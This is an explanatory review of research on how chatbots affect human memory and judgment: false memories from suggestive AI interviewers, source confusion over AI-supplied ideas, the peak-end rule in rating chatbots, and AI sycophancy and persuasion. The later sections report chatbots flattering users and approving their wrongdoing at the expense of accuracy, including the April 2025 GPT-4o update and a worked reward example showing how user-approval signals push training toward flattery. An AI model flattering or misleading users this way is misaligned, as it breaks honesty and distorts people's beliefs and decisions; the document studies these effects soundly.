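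Someone who wasn't watching the door but learns from the police that the robbers came by car has good reason to believe it, but would be mistaken to say "I saw it". Psychologists explain this mistake with the source-monitoring framework, which *Face/Off*, a study of fake film clips, summarises. According to the framework, people work out where a memory came from when they recall it, rather than storing a reliable label with it, so they can mistake something they were told for something they saw.

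The effect of warnings suggests that false details often leave the original memory intact. If a warning after the event makes people reject a false detail, they must still be able to tell it apart from what they saw. Techniques that build witnesses' confidence suggest the same. *Inducing resistance to the misinformation effect by means of reinforced self-affirmation* describes one that combines self-affirmation with positive feedback. If it works even when people receive it after the false details, some of them must have remembered correctly but lacked the confidence to rely on their memory.

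The robbery experiment provides some evidence against pure compliance. Participants took the second test online a week later, without the chatbot, and reported no fewer false memories. They may still have wanted to be consistent with their first answers, or have remembered what the "records" supposedly contained. A better test would ask participants where they had learned each detail, with "the video", "the interviewer" and "both" among the possible answers, and pay them for correct answers.

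The distinction between deferring to the interviewer and having a changed memory matters less to a court than to psychologists, because a witness who testifies to a tattoo that did not exist does the same harm either way. It matters a great deal for prevention, because a warning can help a witness who is merely deferring but may come too late for one whose memory has changed.

### Can anyone implant a whole event?

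The AI experiments changed details of things people had really seen or read, but psychologists have also tried to make people remember entire events that never happened. In the "lost in the mall" study of 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell worked with each participant's relatives to make up a story about the participant getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. After a few interviews, about a quarter of the 24 participants remembered all or part of it. The share was 35% in a 2023 repeat in Ireland with 123 people, and about 30% in Scoboria and colleagues' combined analysis of eight memory-implantation studies.

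Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports that Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined the transcripts from the Irish study. The false story had six main details, such as crying and being helped by an elderly woman. People whom the investigators had judged to have a false memory recalled on average only one and a half of these with any confidence, and 30% recalled none. Half of them described experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost at another time or place. Participants were also much less likely to say they remembered the event than the investigators were to judge that they did.

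Loftus and colleagues cite two replies to this criticism, both arguing that people always build memories partly from fragments of real experience, so a false memory can contain true details. This answers the criticism well when someone who once got lost in a supermarket now remembers the same thing happening in the mall, but poorly when someone doesn't recall being lost at all, which was true of 20% of the people credited with a full false memory and 58% of those credited with a partial one.

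The rate of false memories depends heavily on how researchers define them. In a study by Shaw and Porter, 70% of participants appeared to form false memories of having committed a crime as teenagers. A later analysis using different criteria classified only 26% as having false memories and 43% as having false beliefs, meaning they accepted that the event had happened but didn't remember it. Loftus has written about the history of this dispute and is also a party to it, because she led the original "lost in the mall" study.

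The dispute does not affect the evidence for false memories of details, which is much stronger. But it is a reason to doubt claims that a chatbot could make people remember whole events that never happened. The classic studies used stories that seemed to come from a participant's own family, and a chatbot lacks a family's authority about someone's childhood. It might gain some if it had access to years of the person's messages and photographs.

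### Chatbots that help witnesses remember

Dando and Adam (2025) found in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that a chatbot can also improve memory. Ninety people watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, a third described it to a person, and the rest gave no early account. ChatCharlie followed police guidance for first interviews and asked straightforward questions without suggesting answers. A week later, everyone had a full in-person interview, in which they could report up to 111 correct details.

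| Early account | Correct details | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

Both early accounts helped people remember more, and the two groups that gave them did not differ significantly in the number of correct details. Dando and Adam also write that early accounts reduced the number of invented details, but their averages show the fewest invented details in the group that gave no early account. The gain in correct details is much clearer than any reduction in invented ones.

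Recalling an event soon afterwards strengthens the memory of it, so a paper form with the same questions might have worked as well as ChatCharlie, but the experiment did not test one. It also did not expose participants to false information. An early memory test can sometimes make people more susceptible to false details they encounter later, so giving ChatCharlie a careful account may not protect a witness who then reads a wrong one in the news.

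ChatCharlie and Chan's police chatbot therefore had opposite effects because they asked different kinds of question and responded differently to the answers. The same factors matter when language models write their own questions. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed a film to 78 children aged six to eight. Each child was then interviewed about it, either by an untrained adult or by a researcher asking questions written by ChatGPT. The children gave less false information in total in the ChatGPT interviews, but only because those interviews had fewer questions. Per question, they gave about the same amount of false information and more correct information. Comparing ChatGPT with trained interviewers would be a harder test, though children often first disclose abuse to teachers and other people without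 such training.

Witnesses might also use a chatbot to write their statements. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a robbery video and wrote statements with GPT-4. About half used a version instructed to follow guidelines for interviewing witnesses, with open questions and no leading ones. An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. The guidelines may have helped people judge their own memories, because those who thought they had a clear picture of the event tended to score higher only in the group with guidelines. With so few people, this could easily be chance. Everyone used GPT-4, so the experiment can't show whether using it helped or harmed memory.

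### Mistakes in an AI's police report

Some police forces use AI to draft incident reports, which witnesses and officers may read before they testify. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

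Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: asking people to watch actively for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. Both were largely effective. The footage works because it gives people independent evidence of what happened. Watching for errors doesn't require footage, but it works only if people still remember enough to notice them, so it should help most when they read the report soon after the incident.

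A report can also contain an altered version of what a witness said. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters secretly changed some of the participants' answers about an event they had witnessed. Many participants accepted the changed answers as their own and explained why they had given them, and their later memories of the event shifted to match. An AI that tidies up a witness's statement could have the same effect without anyone intending it. The witness would have little reason to suspect a false detail that seems to come from their own account.

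### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

People can also remember an idea correctly but be wrong about who had it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each solution. They did each step alone for some problems and with a chatbot for others. A week later, they saw these sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones. They had to say which ones they had worked on, and whether the idea and the sentence had each come from themselves or from the AI.

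People were best at identifying the source of an idea when they had come up with it and written the sentence alone. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was theirs and they had written the sentence with the AI. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these figures don't mean that people were almost always wrong. For example, if someone correctly identifies the source of 90% of the ideas they developed alone, their odds are 9 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% gives 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct, and lowering them by 86% gives 1.26 to 1, or about 56% correct.

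Participants remembered the source better when they used the AI for both the idea and the sentence than when they used it for only one. This fits the source-monitoring account. Someone who has written a sentence about an AI's idea remembers the effort of writing, and can easily mistake it for the effort of coming up with the idea. If the AI did everything, there is no such effort to confuse. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

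The experiment had no human partner for comparison, and people also make this mistake with each other. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had brainstormed together later unknowingly claimed one another's ideas as their own. But a colleague can object that the idea was theirs, which a chatbot does not do unprompted.

This is a failure of memory, unlike the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people do not name the AI. Journals and courts increasingly ask people to declare which parts of a text came from an AI, sometimes months after they wrote it. A false declaration may then be an honest mistake, whether people claim the AI's idea as their own or, as some will, credit the AI with an idea that was theirs.

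## Judging an interaction by its peak and its end: the peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by roughly the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and almost ignore how long it lasted. They can therefore misjudge how good a conversation was even if they remember every fact about it correctly. If people judge chatbots and robots this way, their opinion of a machine depends on when it makes mistakes as well as how many it makes.

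### When a longer ordeal seems better

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds plus another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 picked the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

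The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user rates each moment of a conversation from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

| Conversation | Average of all moments | Worst moment | End | Average of worst moment and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 2, 4 | 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The extra moment lowers the average, but the peak-end rule predicts that the user will remember the longer conversation as better. The example treats the worst moment as the most intense. If the best moment were the most intense, the rule would give 4 for the shorter conversation and 5 for the longer one, so the user would still remember the longer one as better.

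Whether this is a mistake depends on what happened in the extra moment. Correcting the bad answer would be a good reason to think better of the conversation, but a polite goodbye rated 4, the middle of the scale, would not.

The rule is well supported for experiences in general. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgments and the peak and end of the experience. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end did. The correlation can't show that people use only two moments, because an experience with a good peak and end usually has a good average too. The cold-water experiment is more informative because the peak-end rule and the total amount of pain predict opposite choices. Alaybek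 and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper in which Tully and Meyvis question whether endings inherently carry extra weight.

### A robot that fails last

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot delivered all the parts in two videos, some of them in two and none in the other two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the failures first, in the middle or last. Participants rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video, then played a short memory game and rated the robot as a whole on the same scale.

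| Position of the failures | Competence, average of the six video ratings | Competence, recalled at the end | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

The three groups rated the individual videos about equally. But people who saw the failures last recalled the robot as much less competent than their own earlier ratings implied, and trusted it about one point less than the other groups did.

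This is a recency effect, in which the latest information carries the most weight. It does not establish the full peak-end rule, because every group saw the same number of videos, with the same successes and failures. To test the rule, the researchers also needed to vary how bad the worst moment was and how long the series lasted.

The results roughly fit the rule, but people who simply give extra weight to recent bad moments would produce the same pattern. If a success counts as 7, a partial success as 4 and a failure as 1, the six videos average 4. The worst moment and the end also average 4 when the last video shows a success, but only 1 when it shows a failure. The rule therefore predicts that a good ending leaves the memory close to the overall average, while a bad one pulls it far down.

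Some of the lost trust may also be reasonable. A machine that starts well and then fails twice might be breaking down, so its latest performance could be the best guide to its next one. That possibility can't justify the lower competence ratings, which concerned what the robot had already done.

Luebbers and colleagues found no primacy effect, in which the earliest information carries extra weight, but with about 18 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. They cite a study in which people watched a Frisbee player demonstrate skills and gave more weight to the early demonstrations when they judged the player only at the end. In another, about imaginary hotel stays, bad events mattered more when they came late and good events when they came early. Xu and Howard found that first impressions of a robot influenced trust in its advice even after it had malfunctioned. These results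 suggest that either early or late information can carry more weight. The experiment with the robot arm had no human worker for comparison.

### A kind act at the end of a video

Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, tested whether a good ending could make people more generous. Their 136 participants in Japan watched a video of animated robots tidying a meeting room. When one robot's battery ran out, another shared some of its power. Some participants saw this act of kindness at the end of the video, and others saw it at the beginning. Participants then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to the robot that had run out of power.

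Participants who saw the kind act last offered 512 yen on average, compared with 409 yen for those who saw it first. If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 4% of such experiments (*p* = 0.039), just below the usual 5% threshold. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 5 to 200 yen, so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing. Even if the true effect equals the observed one, a repeat with the same number of participants would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time.

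Hang and colleagues also tested whether people would give more after seeing both a selfish robot and a kind one, and found no significant difference. A common correction for testing two hypotheses lowers the significance threshold to 2.5%, and the result for the ending would not meet it. But the researchers had predicted that result and calculated the sample size in advance, so they did not just pick the best of many comparisons. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, though it is still weak evidence for deciding how to design robots.

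A successful repeat would still not confirm the peak-end rule. Both groups saw the same act of kindness, so again only its position varied. The rule also concerns how people judge a past experience, but these participants decided how much to give. They may have offered more because the robot's flat battery was fresh in their minds. Hang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changing only the peak or only the end of a series of tasks did not significantly change people's preferences, but changing both did. If that holds generally, experiments that vary only the order may miss part of the effect.

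### A chatbot that breaks down

The participants in both of these experiments only watched videos. But in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024), 257 people in Britain used a chatbot for three banking tasks. For some participants, the chatbot failed on the first, second or third task. It misunderstood the request, asked them to rephrase it and then replied that it could not help. The others had no breakdown.

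After each task, participants rated their trust in the chatbot's help from 1 to 7. At the end, they rated their trust in the chatbot overall on the same scale. The table gives the averages for the more serious tasks, such as asking about an unknown transaction. The last two columns are calculated from the task ratings.

| Breakdown | Trust, task 1 | Trust, task 2 | Trust, task 3 | Overall trust | Average of the three tasks | Average of worst and last task |
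|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| First task | 1.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Second task | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Third task | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The later the breakdown came, the less people trusted the chatbot overall. This was also true for routine tasks, where overall trust was 5.3 without a breakdown, 4.4 with one in the first task, 3.9 with one in the second and 3.7 with one in the third.

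The peak-end rule predicts a much steeper fall. If people had averaged the worst and last tasks, overall trust after a breakdown in the third task would have been 1.2, but it was 3.3. The plain average of all three tasks fits the first three rows well and is too high only for the last. People seem to have considered every task and given some extra weight to a failure at the end. This comparison is rough because the overall questions were about whether people could depend on the chatbot for customer service in general, and their answers may also have reflected experience with other chatbots.

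Følstad and colleagues give two explanations for the effect of order. People may remember a recent breakdown more easily, or later successes may restore trust, which can't happen if the breakdown comes last. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have some people do something unrelated after the breakdown while others complete another task with the chatbot. If trust recovered equally in both groups, time alone would be enough to restore it.

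Trust in the chatbot's help rose from about 1 to between 5 and 6 as soon as it completed the next task, and people's mood recovered too, with some describing themselves as "relieved" or "reassured". By contrast, many people who saw a forecasting model make mistakes refused to use it again. But each question about the chatbot's help concerned only the task just finished, which people could see it had completed, so the answers are a weaker measure of lasting damage than overall trust. Even after two later successes, overall trust was 4.3, compared with 5.1 for people who had no breakdown.

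The experiment required everyone to continue after the breakdown. In ordinary use, people might give up and call the bank, so the conversation would end with the breakdown. Følstad and colleagues therefore advise companies to encourage users to continue. The study did not measure whether people who trusted the chatbot less would avoid it next time.

### Evidence from other conversations

The banking chatbot matched requests to a fixed list and gave prewritten replies. A search found no tests of the full peak-end rule with chatbots built on large language models. The closest experiment concerns people's mood. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed topics such as gratitude or depression with a chatbot for about five minutes each, then reported how happy they were. A language model scored how positive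 each of their messages was.

The tone of the first message predicted happiness most strongly (weight 2.20), followed by the last (0.97). The weight of the messages in between (0.55) was not statistically significant. People wrote their first message before the chatbot had replied, so its tone reflected the assigned topic and their own experiences, and its large weight may not be a primacy effect. The weight of the last message looks like a recency effect. Heffner and colleagues did not ask how good the conversation had been, or test whether its most intense moment mattered more than the others.

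In an older study, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers did rate the chatbot as a whole, after marking each of its six replies. Their marks for later replies were more closely related to the final rating, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias. But the first replies were often just greetings and may have deserved less weight.

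Giving more weight to the end can also be reasonable. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than earlier turns did. Someone who wants a restaurant recommendation can sensibly judge the conversation largely by whether the chatbot made a good one.

There is even less evidence on duration. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), versions of a chatbot set to three, five and seven questions received average satisfaction scores of 3.44, 3.57 and 4.33 out of 5 on questions that suited a longer conversation, and the ordinary version received 3.64. Longer conversations may have produced better answers, so these scores do not show whether people neglect duration. An experiment on the full rule would have to vary the worst answer, the last answer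 and the length separately, while keeping the other answers the same.

### What a rating at the end of a chat measures

Many services ask for a rating as soon as a chat ends. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that recency effects are stronger when people judge immediately, so the ending may have the most influence then. Two chatbots that make the same mistakes could get different ratings because one tends to make them later. A company comparing two versions might also choose the one with the warmer goodbye, even if its answers are no better. Some companion apps even try to keep users from leaving.

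These effects depend on users noticing the mistakes. The robot visibly left parts behind, and the banking chatbot said it could not help. A language model's wrong answer may look as good as a right one, and the user may discover the error days after giving five stars. The rating then does not reflect the error, wherever it came in the conversation. People who leave in frustration may not give a rating, which would make the average rating too high.

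Luebbers and colleagues recommend asking for ratings throughout an interaction and averaging them, because in their experiment these ratings were about the same whatever the order. They warn that too many questions can bore or tire people. For chatbots, estimating satisfaction automatically may avoid this problem. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) evaluates systems that estimate a user's satisfaction with each reply from that user's earlier ratings and stated reasons for dissatisfaction. These estimates won't reveal errors the user didn't notice, because they still measure satisfaction.

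A single final rating can still be the right measure for some purposes. In the cold-water experiment, students almost always chose to repeat the trial they remembered as easier, even when their memory misled them. Customers' remembered impression of a chatbot may likewise predict whether they will come back better than the average of their ratings for each reply. To find out whether the chatbot gives good answers, a company has to check the answers themselves.

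## Agreement, flattery and argument: how chatbots persuade

People who rate a reply straight away often judge whether they liked it rather than whether it was right, and they tend to like agreement. This preference for agreement is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring what fits one's views. For example, someone who is sure a colleague treated them unfairly may look for a listener who agrees, and then find that listener unusually perceptive. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

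Chatbots also change people's minds by arguing against their views, which confirmation bias can't explain. People might be deferring to a machine or responding to good reasons. Researchers try to separate these causes because a bias helps a false claim as much as a true one, whereas good reasons should mostly help true ones.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT then used. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The updated model flattered them and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

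OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning. A model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

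An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.95. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

honest: 0.9 − 0.3*w*; flattering: 0.6 + 0.35*w*.

The honest reply scores higher overall when *w* is below about 0.46. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still gives the honest reply a higher score.

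OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers, just as they may give them a thumbs-up.

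In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That will help only if people eventually tire of flattery. In its second account, OpenAI went further, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users in a trial liked the model.

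The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. We also can't learn from it how agreement affects what people believe, because that requires an experiment.

### Agreement with and without praise

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) treated agreeing with users and praising them as two separate parts of sycophancy. In the experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

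| Chatbot's position | Authenticity with praise | Authenticity with a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Presented both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Agreement made a chatbot that praised people seem less sincere, but it made a neutral one seem more sincere. People who found the chatbot more sincere also trusted it more, so trust followed the same pattern. One participant whose chatbot had both praised and agreed with them compared it to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because "I was making good points". People can evidently discount flattery when they notice it, so a sycophantic chatbot that doesn't compliment them may mislead them more.

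The evidence for this is modest. Participants rated the praising chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), so the two tones may not have differed enough for a good test. The conversations had no significant overall effect on attitudes to self-driving cars. People whose chatbot agreed with them in a neutral tone kept or strengthened their original opinion in 73% of cases, compared with 57% for those who heard both sides in the same tone. Sun and Wang report no significance test for this difference.

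A chatbot that disagrees can change more minds even though people trust it less. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot opposed whatever the student argued, one supported it, and one gave an argument for each side.

| Chatbot | Trust (1 to 7) | Students who changed their stance |
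|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others. The difference in trust between the balanced and agreeing chatbots could be due to chance. The opposing chatbot also changed significantly more stances than the balanced one. But a third of the students changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, so some of the 59% would probably have done so anyway. The researchers also counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change.

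These results are another reason not to use trust ratings to measure influence. Some of the distrust was justified. The opposing chatbot had instructions to disagree with everything, so when students adopted its view, it sometimes switched to the view they had just given up. One student called it unreliable for this reason.

Students who talked to the agreeing chatbot may have picked up its agreeable manner, though perhaps only in what they said. After the chatbot conversation, each student discussed the same question with a person who argued against them. Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with this person in 49% of the exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing chatbot.

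### Advice after a quarrel

Agreement can do more harm when someone asks whether they have behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, excessive approval of users' actions, perspectives or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

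The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged that they were. On average, 11 language models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The human approval rate was zero because of how the researchers had selected the posts, so the 51% doesn't show how much more approving the models are in general. In a separate set of ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did.

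Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of approval. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference approval made, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends |
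|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in two tones | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled "human" or "AI" | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the approving replies higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot for similar questions. A company that trains its models on users' preferences therefore has a reason to keep the replies approving, as OpenAI discovered. The researchers mostly measured intentions, but they also analysed participants' letters to the other person in the dispute. Half of the letters written after an approving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters of those written after a disapproving one.

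In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but half of the participants believed that a person had written theirs, a comparison that most research on chatbots lacks. This half trusted the writer more, but approval affected both groups' judgment about equally. A warm tone made no significant difference to that judgment. The effect therefore comes from approval itself, and chatbots are a particular problem because they approve so often.

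None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn, disapproval made them more willing to apologise, or both. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral reply hard to write.

It is also reasonable to feel more confident when an adviser agrees, as long as the adviser would have disagreed had one been wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that they were right in a quarrel. A frank friend approves of 90% of people who were right and 10% of those who were wrong. If the friend approves, the chance that the person was right rises to

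0.90/(0.90 + 0.10) = 90%.

Now suppose that a chatbot also approves of 90% of those who were right, but of 51% of those who were wrong, like the models in the forum test. Its approval raises the chance only to

0.90/(0.90 + 0.51) ≈ 64%.

Someone who gives the chatbot's approval the same weight as the friend's will be far too sure of themselves. Participants seem to have made this kind of mistake. They often described approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. This error differs from confirmation bias because a neutral observer who didn't know how often the chatbot approves could also make it. Preferring to return to the approving chatbot fits confirmation bias better.

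### Arguments against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing against it, which suggests that people don't only favour what fits their views. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average. The published abstract reports 2,190 believers, but the trial's public data record, which the researchers revised in September 2026, lists 2,044 in the main analyses.

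This trial could not show why the conversations worked. The chatbot gave many facts, answered each person's own reasons, stayed polite and appeared neutral, and any of these features might have mattered. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments that tested this by removing one feature at a time. If belief falls as much without a feature, that feature is not necessary. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

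| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Chatbot told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
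| Second | Full conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One message tailored to the person's belief | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. One group talked about something else, such as cats and dogs, as a check on regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has changed their mind. Belief fell by only 1.4 points in that group, so regression explains little of the 14.6-point fall.

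Politeness and apparent neutrality may still help a little, because the first experiment could have missed a small effect. Most groups had about 130 people, and the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half of the full effect. The version without evidence also differed in several ways. It cited almost no sources, told more stories and asked participants to think of the people affected, such as the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A participant who had asked about melting steel might have found this evasive. The experiment shows that the arguments mattered as a whole, but not which part of them produced the effect.

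Deference to a machine played only a small part. In three pooled experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell about two points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But the conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. The researchers also cite a study by Boissin and colleagues in which the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, whereas automation bias would predict a clear advantage for the AI.

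These results weaken the case that confirmation bias stops conspiracy believers from responding to evidence. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the full conversation. Most did not, however, and the most committed believers may avoid online studies.

People can also respond to reasons without checking whether they are true. One of the chatbot's arguments was that the flag on the Moon seemed to wave without wind because a horizontal rod along its top edge held it out. This explanation is easy to follow, but participants who didn't look it up had to take the chatbot's word that the rod existed.

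### More facts, and more false ones

Many people worry that chatbots will persuade by using what they know about each user. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age or education, and the topics varied in how strongly people tended to feel about them. When the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is equivalent to the paper's other figure, 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement after the debate (1.812/2.812 = 64.4%).

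The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal information (*p* = 0.04), but the researchers had made a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, reports that the difference is no longer significant (*p* = 0.07). It estimates that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

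A much larger set of experiments suggests it helps only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people who had the conversation and people who didn't. They also varied the models, the instructions and the use of personal information, so they could compare the effects of each within one project.

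| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

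The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the last gain came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial training on text. The small gain from personal information fits the earlier finding that examples from a user's work or hobbies, used alone, made an assistant less persuasive. People also state many of their reasons during a conversation, so giving the chatbot personal information in advance may add little.

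Factual density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, best predicted how persuasive a version would be. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation. These figures measure differences between versions, so they don't show how much of a person's change of mind was caused by facts. The versions with more facts may also have differed in other ways.

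*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In it, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Costello's group, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also found that chatbots became much less persuasive about elections in Canada and Poland when they could not use factual claims.

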